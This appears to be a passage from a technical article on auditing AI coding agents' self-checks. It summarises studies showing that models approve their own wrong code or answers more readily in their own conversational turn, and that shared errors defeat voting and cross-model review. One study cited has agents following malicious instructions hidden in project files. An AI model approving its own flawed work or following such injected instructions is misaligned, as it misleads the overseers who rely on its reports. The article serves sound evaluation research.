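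Auditors also have to decide what to do with tests that fail on the correct program. Yu and colleagues scored the whole suite zero if it contained any such test, while Sion and April dropped only the failing tests. If a suite has 19 sound tests and one based on a misread requirement, the first rule gives it zero and the second scores it on the 19 sound tests. The first rule suits an agent that stops only when every test passes, because one wrong test can force it to break correct code. The second is better for finding out which requirements the tests cover. Under either rule, the auditor should separately report the share of tests that fail on the correct program.

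A high score on seeded faults is weak evidence that an agent will catch the errors that survive its own checks. Cuadron and Gupta took wrong programs that agents had submitted as finished, paired each with a correct program by the same model for the same request, and had ten models review both. The reviewers could write and run their own tests, but these failed the wrong program and passed the correct one in only 2% to 13% of pairs, depending on the reviewer. The tasks and models differ from those in the seeded-fault study, so the two results aren't directly comparable. The wrong programs were also a hard sample, because most had already got past the tests of the agent that wrote them, but the errors that reach users have got past such tests too.

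## Checking in the same session or a fresh one

An agent that has just approved its own work may object to it when asked again in a fresh session, but the fresh session may not be the cause, because a model can give different verdicts under identical conditions. Suppose an auditor checks 100 outputs once in the original session and once in a fresh one, and the verdicts differ on 12. If two checks in the original session also differ on 10, the fresh session explains very little of the disagreement. The auditor therefore has to repeat the check within each kind of session as well as compare verdicts between them.

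Even a clear difference is hard to explain, because a reset changes several things at once.

### What a reset changes

A fresh session may contain only the code of the leave function, without the manager's request, the agent's reasoning or its remark that the test passed. A chat model's input is divided into turns, each marked as coming from the user or the model, and the code also moves from the model's turn in the original session to the user's turn in the fresh one.

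| What the reset changes | How it could affect the verdict | How to vary it alone |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reasoning | The check may repeat "last date minus first", or notice that this rule is wrong | Delete the explanation and keep everything else |
| The original request | Without it, the check can't tell leave days from hotel nights | Include or omit the manager's message |
| Whose turn the work sits in | A model may treat text in its own turn differently from text in a user's message | Move the same code from one turn to the other |
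| Length | A long history may distract from the code | Replace deleted text with unrelated text of the same length |
| Earlier verdicts | "The test passes" may make another pass more likely | Delete the remark but keep the test's output |

### Varying the changes separately

An auditor who compares only two conditions, the full session and the code alone, can miss large effects that cancel each other out. The figures in this invented example are detection rates.

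| | Reasoning kept | Reasoning removed |
|---|---|---|
| Request kept | 60% (full session) | 80% |
| Request removed | 50% | 50% (bare code) |

The fresh session detects 50% of the errors here, compared with 60% for the same session. A fresh session that includes the request would detect 80%, because it leaves out the misleading reasoning but keeps the information needed to recognise the mistake.

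A factorial design avoids this problem by running every combination. Reasoning, request, turn and earlier verdict each have two settings, which gives 16 versions of the context. Unrelated text keeps their length constant. The effect of the reasoning is the average detection rate of the eight versions that include it minus the average of the eight that don't. The auditor calculates its effect on the false-alarm rate the same way. Running a well-chosen half of the 16 versions is enough to separate the four individual effects, but not all the interactions between pairs of them.

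Every version should use the same saved outputs, both correct and wrong, and the same wording, language and tools. Mazaheri and Mazaheri's August 2026 study of mathematics checkers is a useful template. They created four versions by placing an earlier exchange in either the model's turn or the user's, and labelling it as either the model's own work or another model's. The labels were equally long, and they used software to confirm that the four versions were identical once the labels were removed. False-alarm rates across the four versions differed by less than one percentage point on two of the three models but by almost six on the third, so an auditor can't assume that one model's result holds for another.

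### The same error in the model's turn or the user's

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, varied only whether an error appeared in the model's turn or the user's. One item asks for 1 + 1 and gives the answer as 3. In one version, the model's turn already contains the wrong answer, and the model continues from there. In the other, the user's message contains both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replies in a new turn. The test set had 286 trivial items like this one, 1,313 school mathematics problems with a planted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors that language models had actually made.

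Tsui calls the difference the self-correction blind spot:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn / accuracy with the error in the user's message)

Accuracy is the share of items the model finally answers correctly. On the school problems, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 1.9% with the error in its own turn and 65.2% with the error in the user's message, so its blind spot was 1 − 1.9/65.2, or 97%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, none of which was running as a reasoning model (one that writes out long working before it answers). These models could correct many errors in a user's message that they failed to correct in their own turn.

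A ratio like this can be large even when the difference in accuracy is small. On the harder problems, Llama's accuracy was 2.0% in one version and 18.1% in the other. The blind spot was again about 90%, but the change of turn changed accuracy by only about 16 percentage points.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the school problems, average accuracy rose from 18.3% to 79.6%, compared with 88.1% when the error was in the user's message. Nobody had asked the models to check anything, and after "The answer is 3" a model could end its turn. An instruction to review the answer might have much the same effect as "Wait", so 64.5% is not an estimate of how often a requested self-check misses an error.

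The experiment also can't show whether the models became better at recognising errors or just more likely to object, because every item contained an error. A model that says "Wait" after a correct answer may then replace it with a wrong one, as models did in the experiments by Huang and colleagues.

Tsui also found evidence that the turn matters by changing Llama's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing text. Tsui took the average difference between the activations in the two versions and subtracted it while Llama processed errors in its own turn. Accuracy on the school problems rose from 1.9% to 25.8%, while an equally large change in a random direction had no effect. This shows that the turn is part of the cause, but most of the gap to 65.2% remained. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in the direction of the average difference, so it must work mainly in some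 other way.

Two further results limit how far the 64.5% applies to current agents. Reasoning models had a small blind spot, and in some cases a negative one, meaning they did better with the error in their own turn. The effect was also much smaller on natural errors. When three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters received their own uncorrected errors in a user's message, they reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the set of problems. Even this may overstate the benefit of moving the error to a user's message. Tsui counted accuracy in the model's own turn as zero because the model had already left these errors uncorrected, but a second attempt in the same turn might have corrected some of them.

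### Ratings of a model's own code

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, March 2026) compares the ratings ten models gave when asked to check the same work in different positions in a conversation. In the baseline, the user presents a code patch in a new session and asks how correct it is. In a second version, the patch is in the model's previous turn, and the user then asks for a rating. In a third, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single response.

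Telling the model who wrote the patch made little difference. When the patch stayed in the user's message, average risk ratings for insecure code typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale, whether the message named the model itself as the author, named another model or gave no author. Moving the patch into the model's own turn lowered the ratings much more. In one test, where the patches were insecure because the model had followed malicious instructions hidden in the project's files, the move made the model five times as likely to approve them.

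For correctness, the researchers ran the official SWE-bench tests and compared the ratings with the results. The area under the ROC curve was 0.99 in the baseline, 0.92 when the patch was in the previous turn and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one response. The model therefore rated a wrong patch above a correct one in about 11% of pairs when it did both in one response, against 1% in the baseline. The area fell because the ratings of wrong patches rose more than those of correct ones.

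It isn't clear which model these figures describe. The text names Claude Sonnet 4 as the rater, but the caption of the related plot describes ratings of code by GPT-5. The baseline is also surprisingly high compared with the 0.79 that Iyengar found for a judge of software patches. The wrong patches in this set were probably easy to recognise, so the drop of 0.07 to 0.10 may not apply to harder ones.

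The effect was strongest when models rated their own work. With another model's patch in the same positions, the area stayed at 0.99. An auditor who builds an artificial history around someone else's code could therefore miss the effect of position on the agent's reviews of its own code. Saving the agent's real sessions and removing parts of them is a better method. An audit may also need a third position, because an agent may reopen a file it wrote earlier, which puts the code in a tool's output instead of anyone's turn.

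The shift in Claude Sonnet 4's risk ratings didn't consistently shrink or grow when the researchers let it use more tokens for reasoning. Reasoning models may therefore correct a planted arithmetic error as they write and still rate their own code too highly.

### Song's session experiment and its correction

*Cross-Context Review*, by Song Tae-Eun, compares whole sessions instead of isolating one change. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artefacts in Korean: ten pieces of code, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Each contained five planted errors, 150 in all. The same model reviewed every artefact three times under each of four conditions. The table gives the F1 scores, measured against the planted errors.

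| Review | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, work only | 37.2% | 25.0% | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Same session, one review | 25.7% | 28.6% | 19.4% (excluded) | 27.1% |
| Fresh session, request and work | 23.8% | 20.8% | 26.9% | 23.8% |
| Same session, second review | 18.7% | 22.5% | 23.9% | 21.7% |

The first version of the paper tested only run 1, where the fresh review of the work alone clearly beat a single review in the original session (p = 0.008). It also wrongly stated that this ranking held in all three runs, but the fresh review came first only in run 1. The corrected analysis averages the runs and gives 28.6% against 27.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.26).

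The result depends on one excluded run. The session that managed the experiment had copied the reviews into files without keeping the model's original output. For the third run of the single same-session review, 92% of the problem descriptions appear word for word in the script that wrote the files. Song could not confirm that a model had produced them, and left the run out. If it were included, the same-session average would fall to 24.5% and the fresh review would be significantly better (p = 0.043). Excluding the run was right, but the other same-model records also lack original output, so nobody can verify those either.

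The fresh review still beat a second review in the same session, by 28.6% to 21.7% (p = 0.004 after correction for three comparisons). This finding is weaker than it looks, because almost nine tenths of the difference comes from run 1, and in run 3 the two were level. The instructions also differed. According to the prompts in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song's follow-up paper, the second review was to start again from the beginning but concentrate on parts that the first had not mentioned. A reviewer following this instruction may leave out errors it has already reported, which then count as missed in the second review's score.

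Counting both reviews together is fairer. In run 1, the first and second same-session reviews together found 53 of the 150 planted errors. Pairs of fresh reviews found between 45 and 64, depending on the two runs chosen. On this measure, fresh sessions have no clear advantage.

Song's conditions also differ in whether the model can see the request. It can when it reviews in the original session, but not when it reviews the work alone in a fresh one. The review languages differed too, though the two papers give different accounts. *Cross-Context Review* reports that same-session reviews were in Korean and fresh ones in English. The follow-up reports that 20 of the 30 fresh reviews of the work alone were in English in run 1, and that the other conditions were mostly in Korean. The model may review better in English, but the scoring program looked for keywords from the Korean descriptions of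 the errors, so it may have given English reviews too little credit. Nobody has measured either of these opposing effects.

The follow-up paper tests more directly whether a reset changes the result. On average, two fresh reviews of the same artefact shared 52% of the planted errors that either found. Two same-session reviews shared 62%, and one review of each kind shared 60%. Reviews of different kinds therefore overlapped about as much as reviews of the same kind, so this test gives no sign that a reset made the model notice different errors.

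This result may not hold for errors an agent makes on its own. Song planted the errors after the work was written, so they didn't come from mistaken reasoning in the session. If such reasoning is what makes an agent approve its own mistakes, this experiment had little chance of detecting the effect.

### Earlier verdicts on other work

An agent in a long session may have judged many pieces of work before the one being audited. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) tested whether those verdicts affect the next one. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code was ready for production. Each question came either in a fresh session or after 5 to 50 earlier questions about other items. The answers in this history were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. Across 84,088 responses, the model's most frequent answer differed between the fresh session and the one with a history in 15.3%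 of comparisons. Some of these differences must be due to chance, since each comparison rests on about ten answers per condition and models didn't always give the same answer to a question even in fresh sessions.

The paper's numbers indicate an overall shift toward "yes", although its text describes a shift toward "no". For histories of mostly "no", Temkit's score is the share of "no" answers after the history minus the share in a fresh session. The average was −0.113, a fall of 11 percentage points in "no" answers. After evenly split histories, "no" answers fell by 10 points, and after mostly "yes" histories, "yes" answers rose by 5 points.

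A separate measurement supports this reading. In a fresh session, GPT-4.1 Nano gave "yes" an average probability of 13% on the code questions, and Llama 3.2 3B gave it 14%. The probability of "no" could therefore rise by only about 14 points, but their scores after mostly "no" histories were between −0.32 and −0.39. Both models also gave "yes" a higher probability after either kind of history. Judging other work seems to have made the models more lenient, whatever the verdicts were.

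The length of the history made little difference, since five earlier questions had about the same effect as fifty. When Temkit replaced fifty evaluations with fifty factual questions, such as the capital of France, the score on the code questions moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. An auditor who uses filler to keep the length constant should therefore avoid text that contains judgements. However, these histories consisted of short exchanges, so the result may not hold for a session with hundreds of pages of code and command output.

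The effect was larger on questions where the model's answers had already varied in a fresh session. An audit that uses only obvious bugs and flawless code would probably underestimate it.

### An earlier audit and repair

The study by Mazaheri and Mazaheri comes closer to what an agent does during a task. When the model was asked to check a solution, its context held a complete earlier exchange in which it had audited a different solution and then responded to a request to repair it. The solution to be checked and the instructions were the same in every condition. In a control condition, the earlier exchange was equally long but unrelated to auditing.

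The earlier audit lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with the control, across all three models and all five wordings of the instructions. The unrelated exchange alone changed the rate by less than two points, so the effect came mainly from the audit's content.

The false-alarm rate fell because the models needed more evidence before they objected. The criterion c rose in all 15 combinations of model and wording, and the rise was statistically significant in 13 after correction for multiple comparisons. The change in d′ was not significant in any of the 15. But most of the estimated changes were slightly positive, and d′ is harder to measure than c, so a small improvement is still possible.

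Whether such leniency helps depends on how often the agent is right. With one wording, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B detected 90.1% of wrong solutions in a fresh session and 88.5% after an earlier audit, while its false-alarm rate fell by 3.5 points. Among 1,000 outputs from an agent that is right 90% of the time, checking after an earlier audit would miss about two more errors than checking in a fresh session and raise about 32 fewer false alarms. For an agent that is right 30% of the time, it would miss about 11 more errors and raise about 11 fewer false alarms.

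Mazaheri and Mazaheri also examined 50 of Ministral's false alarms from fresh sessions and judged 41 plainly wrong, so reducing false alarms was an improvement in that case. A stricter check that raises fewer unfounded alarms to begin with would benefit less from such a reduction.

For Ministral, an earlier audit that found a real error reduced later false alarms even more than an ordinary earlier audit did. This result agrees with Temkit's numbers, where mostly "no" histories moved the models further toward "yes" than mostly "yes" histories did. However, the paper presents it as evidence against Temkit's account, in which a history of negative verdicts should make a model more negative. Both studies suggest that a model that has already judged other work will object less readily than it would in a fresh session.

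The finding does not apply to every checker. Two Gemma models had failed a screening test because their false-alarm rates hardly changed when they were told to be stricter or more lenient. In one of them, the earlier audit increased the false-alarm rate by 1.6 points. With reasoning switched on, the two Qwen models raised far fewer false alarms, but an earlier audit still reduced them by nearly a fifth.

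### What a fresh session loses

The most important information missing from a fresh session is usually the request, together with anything the user said later. If the manager mentioned halfway through that public holidays don't count as leave, a reviewer who sees only the first message may flag correct code for skipping them. The history may also show that the agent never managed to test leave requests that run into the next year, and a reviewer who knew this would check those first.

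In Song's experiment, adding the request to a fresh session didn't help. The average F1 score was 23.8% with the request and 28.6% without it, a difference that was not quite significant (p = 0.057). But a reviewer could recognise many of the planted errors without the request. In a calculator for Korean working days, for example, the planted error made the program count Saturdays as working days. The leave function's code, by contrast, looks sensible unless the reviewer knows what the manager wanted counted.

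A good way to set up a fresh check is to give the reviewer the user's exact messages, the finished work, and the raw output of any commands the reviewer can't easily rerun. The agent's explanation and verdict should be left out. The agent's summary is a poor substitute for the user's messages because it may state a misreading as the requirement. For example, "The function returns the last date minus the first, as requested" would pass the agent's misreading on to the reviewer.

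Checking work in a fresh session can take less computation than checking it in the original one. *Cross-Context Review* estimates that a fresh review processes about 5,000 tokens, while the session that produced the work typically holds over 50,000. However, a follow-up question in the original session can reuse stored computation, which Khullar and colleagues give as a reason developers might choose that session. A fresh reviewer that has to reopen a large project may also need as much text as the original session did.

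### Why the studies disagree

The size of the effect depends partly on whether anyone asked the model for a check. Tsui found a large difference in models that were only continuing their own text, and adding one word removed most of it. Khullar and colleagues asked for a rating and found a smaller but still important difference, mainly when a model rated its own work. Song asked for a review of planted errors and found no reliable advantage for a fresh session over a single review in the original one. Song's experiment could also have missed a moderate effect, because it used 30 artefacts and scores varied by more than 13 points between runs of the same condition.

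Models were usually more willing to object in a fresh session, but Song's experiment is again an exception. A fresh-session review that covered only the work reported an average of 4.5 problems per artefact, compared with 5.6 for a single same-session review. Its reports were more often right, but it found a slightly smaller share of the planted errors. Asking for a list of problems may work differently from asking for a verdict, because the reviewer will probably look for something to list in either session.

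A reset also doesn't change the model's knowledge or habits. Jin and colleagues found that models were more lenient toward their own errors even in fresh sessions. If an agent always calculates the length of leave by subtracting the first date from the last, it may get the same wrong answer in a fresh session.

Three versions of the check are enough for a first audit: the original session, a fresh session with the user's messages and the work, and a fresh session with the work alone. Each version should check the same correct and wrong outputs at least twice. If the second version detects more errors than the first at a similar false-alarm rate, the fresh session is worth using, and the full factorial design can show which part of the history reduced detection. If detection and false alarms rise together, the reset may only have made the check stricter, and changing the check's instructions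 might have the same effect and keep the history.

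## When the check shares the original error

Shared errors are mistakes that the check repeats or accepts for the same reason that the agent first made them. A fresh session has a fair chance of noticing a careless slip in subtracting the dates, but it will probably approve the function if the model has learned the wrong rule for counting leave. The outcome is similar if the model misreads an ambiguous request the same way twice, or lacks a fact that it needs both times.

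### Independent programs that fail together

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether 27 separately written versions of one program failed independently. The versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. Their conclusion, as quoted by the engineering writer Ganssle, covers only "the particular problem" in the experiment. Some advocates of multiversion programming attacked the work anyway. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight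 & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misstating it.

Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a random half of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on 0.5% of all inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on 0.5% × 0.5% = 0.0025% of inputs. Instead, they both fail on 1% × 50% × 50% = 0.25%, a hundred times as often.

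*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents. It used the original specification, for a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. Five agent systems running 23 models made 69 attempts in Python, Rust and Pascal, and 48 of the programs passed 200 screening tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

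Most of the shared failures came from the same geometric mistake. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is much larger than the smallest circle containing them when the points lie almost in a line. The published figures imply that about 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. These programs came from different agents and covered all three languages.

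Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. But much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without that program, the average for single programs would have been about 173. Whenever two of the three programs shared the circle mistake, the vote gave the wrong answer on all 419 inputs.

Results from one specification may not generalize. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, keeping the solutions that passed three basic tests. On an average problem, 65.9% of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The figure was 72% on edge cases, such as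 the largest permitted input. Voting among three solutions brought 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and 27% when all three came from the same model. Telling the models to reason step by step or to find an unconventional solution made almost no difference, so telling a model to "take a fresh look" when it checks its work may not help much either.

### Lenient to everyone or lenient to itself

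These experiments compared programs rather than checks. A checker sees the finished work, which might help it notice a mistake or lead it to conclude that there is none.

If a model accepts 75% of its own wrong outputs, it may accept wrong outputs too readily whoever wrote them, it may make errors that are hard for any checker to detect, or it may accept its own errors more readily than others' errors. Separating these explanations takes more than an ordinary self-check. In a crossed design, several models do the same tasks, the auditor keeps the wrong outputs, and every model judges all of them in fresh sessions that hide who wrote what. The figures in this invented example are the shares of wrong outputs that each checker accepts.

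| | Errors by A | Errors by B | Errors by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked by A | 86% | 67% | 80% |
| Checked by B | 50% | 75% | 67% |
| Checked by C | 33% | 33% | 75% |

Model C accepts 75% of its own errors and 33% of other models' errors, while B accepts 75% of its own and about 58% of the others'. C's gap is wider partly because C is a strict checker and its own errors are hard to detect, so the wider gap doesn't by itself show that C is more biased toward its own errors than B.

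Converting the acceptance rates to odds separates these effects. The odds of acceptance are the number of outputs accepted for each one rejected, so 75% means odds of 3. Every figure in the table follows from the same rules. The odds start at 1, then double if A is checking and halve if C is. They also double if C made the error, and triple if the checker made the error itself. This tripling is the same for all three models, so none is more biased towards its own errors than the others.

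In a real audit, the auditor has the table and infers the factors from it. Inferring a separate partiality factor for each model requires at least three models, because with two, the table has only four figures but there are five unknowns.

### Six models judging one another's errors

*Verification Mirage*, by Jin and colleagues, used this design with questions about medical images. When checking their own answers, the six models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones and, based on the paper's reported balanced accuracy, about 81% of the correct ones. The detection rate was therefore 29% and the false-alarm rate about 19%. These models were poor checkers in general, so the 71% is weak evidence about shared errors.

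The crossed comparison does address shared errors. It has 122,364 judgements, because all six models judged each of 20,394 wrong answers. The statistical model adds up these terms to predict the logarithm of the odds of acceptance:

| Term | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Checker | Some models accept more wrong answers, whoever wrote them |
| Author | Some models' errors are easier to accept, whoever is checking |
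| Dataset | The five sets of questions differ |
| Own error, estimated for each checker | The extra leniency when checker and author are the same model |
| Question | Wrong answers to some questions are easier to accept |
| Input | Several judgements concern the same input |
| Question and checker together | A checker may be unusually lenient on one question, perhaps because it misunderstands it |

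The last three are random effects. The analysis estimates how much results vary across questions, inputs and combinations of question and checker, instead of reporting a separate result for each. Without them, it would treat the judgements as independent, although they cover only 4,646 questions, and would overstate the certainty of the results.

The own-error odds ratio, which corresponds to the factor of three in the invented example, ranged across the six models from 2.32 for Lingshu-7B to 8.53 for MedGemma-1.5-4B. If a checker would accept another model's wrong answer half the time, it would accept its own wrong answer 70% of the time at a ratio of 2.32 and 90% of the time at 8.53. The average effect is smaller, because many answers are almost certain to pass or fail whoever wrote them. In a second test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the models accepted their own wrong answers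 about 18 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers.

They also accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often. More than half of the leniency was therefore a general preference for their own work, which lets more errors through but also prevents some false alarms. The remaining 7 points (95% interval 2 to 12) would be leniency specific to errors. This part of the finding is much less secure, because most of it comes from Gemma-4-E4B, and the average without that model would be about 3 points. No single model showed a significant difference in odds after correction for multiple tests.

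Jin and colleagues do not establish what causes the checker's extra leniency. The checker may recognise a familiar style, or it may accept an answer because it would have given the same one. An auditor could distinguish these explanations by having the checker also answer each question without seeing the answer under review. If the checker is more lenient only toward answers that match its own, a shared mistake is the more likely cause.

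### The same answer again

Jin and colleagues ran part of that test by taking answers known to be wrong and having the same model solve each question again without seeing its earlier answer. In 79.0% of cases, the new answer repeated the error or was compatible with it. In a stricter count of 1,503 wrong answers, 75.7% of the new answers had the same error, 16.0% had a different or unresolved one, and 8.3% were correct. When the models used this method as a check, accepting an answer if their new one agreed with it, they accepted about 90% of wrong answers on average, which is worse than when they were just asked for a verdict.

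Some of this repetition may come from the test settings. At least one of the re-solving tests used the original prompt at temperature 0, where a model should mostly repeat its answer even if it has no lasting misconception. An auditor who wants to measure shared errors should reword the question or use a higher temperature.

The models' verdicts also depended surprisingly little on the image. The researchers replaced each image with the most similar other image from the same dataset. Of the answers that had passed with the original image, 66.4% of the wrong ones and 70.4% of the correct ones still passed. A similar scan may well show the same condition, so this doesn't prove that the models ignored the image. But a check that relied on the scan's details should have changed its verdict more often.

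In another experiment, a model answered a question, checked its answer in a fresh session, and received the verdict and explanation before answering again. After five rounds, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers, depending on the dataset, were still wrong and had passed the check, while 1.5% to 5.9% had become correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. The feedback template asked for a "corrected answer" even when the previous one had passed, which may have led the models to abandon some correct answers.

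The six models are small, mostly with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and free for anyone to download. They gave short answers about medical images and had no tools. In a separate comparison, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points higher on medical images than on general ones. The 71% therefore shouldn't be applied to a current coding agent. Other models may also be partial to their own errors, since all six were, but only a crossed audit of the coding agent and its competitors could confirm this for that agent.

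### Checkers from other families

If a model's own mistakes are the hardest for it to detect, a different model should be a better checker. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine sets of problems. They compared self-checks with checks by other models from the same family, such as a larger and a smaller Qwen3, and by models from other families. The verifier gain was smallest for self-checks and largest for checks by other families.

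This comparison is less well controlled than the one by Jin and colleagues because it doesn't adjust for how hard the errors are to catch. Checkers from a different model family may appear better partly because the errors a strong model checks in other models' work are easier to catch than its own.

Lu and colleagues also measured how similar two models' solutions were by converting the text to lists of numbers and comparing them. The more similar the solutions, the more wrong ones the checker accepted, even when the models came from different families. This is consistent with shared errors, although strong models may also resemble one another because they are strong.

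In the two Qwen families, reasoning training made models better solvers but less useful checkers of their own work. False acceptance in self-checks rose and verifier gain fell, although false alarms also fell. The same training made the models better at checking other families' work. A better model may therefore justify changing what the old model checks, but not trusting the new model's approval of its own work.

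The kind of task also matters, and checks helped most with mathematics, logic and Sudoku. A model can check a finished Sudoku by looking for repeated digits, even if it can't solve the puzzle. But to check a claim about chemistry, it usually needs the same fact it needed to make the claim. When checking and solving take different knowledge, a model that lacks the knowledge for one is less likely to lack it for the other. Even so, self-checks brought little gain on any of the nine sets.

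A model from a different company may still make the same mistakes as the agent it checks. Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models on one leaderboard to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance.

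More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. On the first leaderboard, having the same developer raised agreement by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. An auditor who replaces a self-check with a check by another company's best model may therefore gain less independence than the auditor might expect from changing companies.

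Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting. Faulty answer keys would also inflate this agreement, since two good models would both give the right answer and be marked wrong.

### One review from each of two models

Song's *When Does a Second Model Help?* compares same-model reviews with reviews of the same 30 artefacts by GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the first run, a fresh review by the model that wrote the work found 56 of the 150 planted errors, and a GPT-5.4 review found 64. The two reviews had 35 errors in common, so together they found 56 + 64 − 35 = 85 (56.7%). Two fresh reviews by the original model together found 64 (42.7%; p = 0.006 for the difference).

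This was the best result for both kinds of pair. Across all combinations of runs, mixed pairs found 44.7% to 56.7% and same-model pairs found 30.0% to 42.7%, so every mixed pair found more than any same-model pair.

The gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than its difference from the original model. On the 29 artefacts with complete results, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The difference of 4 percentage points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Someone who already planned to use GPT-5.4 twice has no clear reason to replace one of its reviews with a self-check.

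Some evidence suggests that the two models noticed different things. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 both found 59% of the errors that either found, compared with 46% for a GPT-5.4 review and one by the original model. When the models were given only the work, the original model had the higher F1 score on code (40.7% against 29.8%), and GPT-5.4 had the higher F1 score on tutorials (40.7% against 24.5%). The paper didn't test these differences for significance.

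Another model also has its own gaps in knowledge. The other models produced 1,995 reports that matched no planted error, and a keyword search classed 136 of them as claims that a real feature or tool did not exist. A reviewer model that lacks information about a recent product may raise this kind of false alarm every time.

All of these errors were planted, so the results can't show whether a second model is more useful for mistakes the original model made through ignorance or misreading.

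### Evidence that models can detect their own errors

Some errors do not come from a gap in knowledge. A person may fail to recall a name and still recognise that the one they just said is wrong. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in Gemma 3 27B. The model answered 7,227 factual questions at temperature 0 and got 75.5% right. After it judged each answer and tried again without outside feedback, its accuracy rose to 79.2%.

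The verdicts were lenient but informative. The model approved 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, so more than four in five of the answers it rejected were wrong. Its d′ was 1.67 and its c was 1.34, in the sign convention used here. If the evidence for correct and wrong answers follows two normal distributions with equal variance, a neutral threshold would detect about 80% of the errors and flag about 20% of the correct answers. An auditor who finds a self-check with a high false-acceptance rate should therefore try stricter instructions before concluding that the model can't detect its errors.

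The same study also supports the idea that a model's own errors are harder for it to detect. When Gemma judged wrong answers it had not given, d′ was 2.57 for the most plausible and higher for the rest.

Kumaran and colleagues then looked for information that the model didn't express by training a simple classifier on its activations just after the answer. Among wrong answers, the classifier predicted which ones the model would flag, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.96, compared with about 0.72 for the best combination of stated confidence and other outward signs. Predicting which revised answers would be correct is more useful than predicting the model's verdict. The classifier's area for that task was only 0.61, though outward signs did no better than chance.

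Training can also improve checking. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) had small Qwen2.5 models solve mathematics problems, then rewarded them only for judging those solutions correctly. The table gives the trained models' accuracy at judging solutions by another model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

| | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
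|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training the models to check solutions helped all three, but for the largest one it was barely better than ordinary training to solve problems. Chen and colleagues also report that the models judged their own solutions better. The training compared every verdict with a known answer, which gave the models information they didn't have before, so these results don't show that a model can correct its misconceptions just by thinking harder.

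### New evidence or another opinion

Only some remedies for shared errors give the check evidence besides a model's judgement, as the leave function illustrates.

| Remedy | What it adds | Would it expose the error? |
|---|---|---|
| The same model judges again | Another opinion from the same source | Probably not, if the model has learned the wrong rule |
| Another model judges | An opinion with partly different gaps | Only if that model reads the request differently |
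| The agent lists the days from 3 to 7 March and counts them | A different calculation | Yes, unless it also leaves the last day off the list |
| The manager supplies a worked example | A fact from outside the model | Yes, if the agent runs the function on it |

Voting can make a shared error look more certain. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a program has to find the last position where a number is smaller than the one before it, and return −1 if there is none. A model wrote 30 formal specifications of this task. Only five were correct, and eight shared the same mistake of allowing −1 even when such a position existed, so a vote would have chosen the mistake.

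Dai and colleagues had the model write each specification in two artificial languages, designed so that the same idea needs a differently structured formula in each. They accepted a specification only if a solver, a program for analyzing logical formulas, proved the two versions equivalent. On two sets of programming tasks, the accepted specifications that allowed the correct outputs rejected 98.6% and 96.2% of buggy programs, compared with 92.8% and 78.3% for the best competing method. The comparison helps because a mistake in constructing the formula is less likely to occur in both versions. A misreading of the request could still affect both, and the solver would then prove two wrong specifications equivalent.

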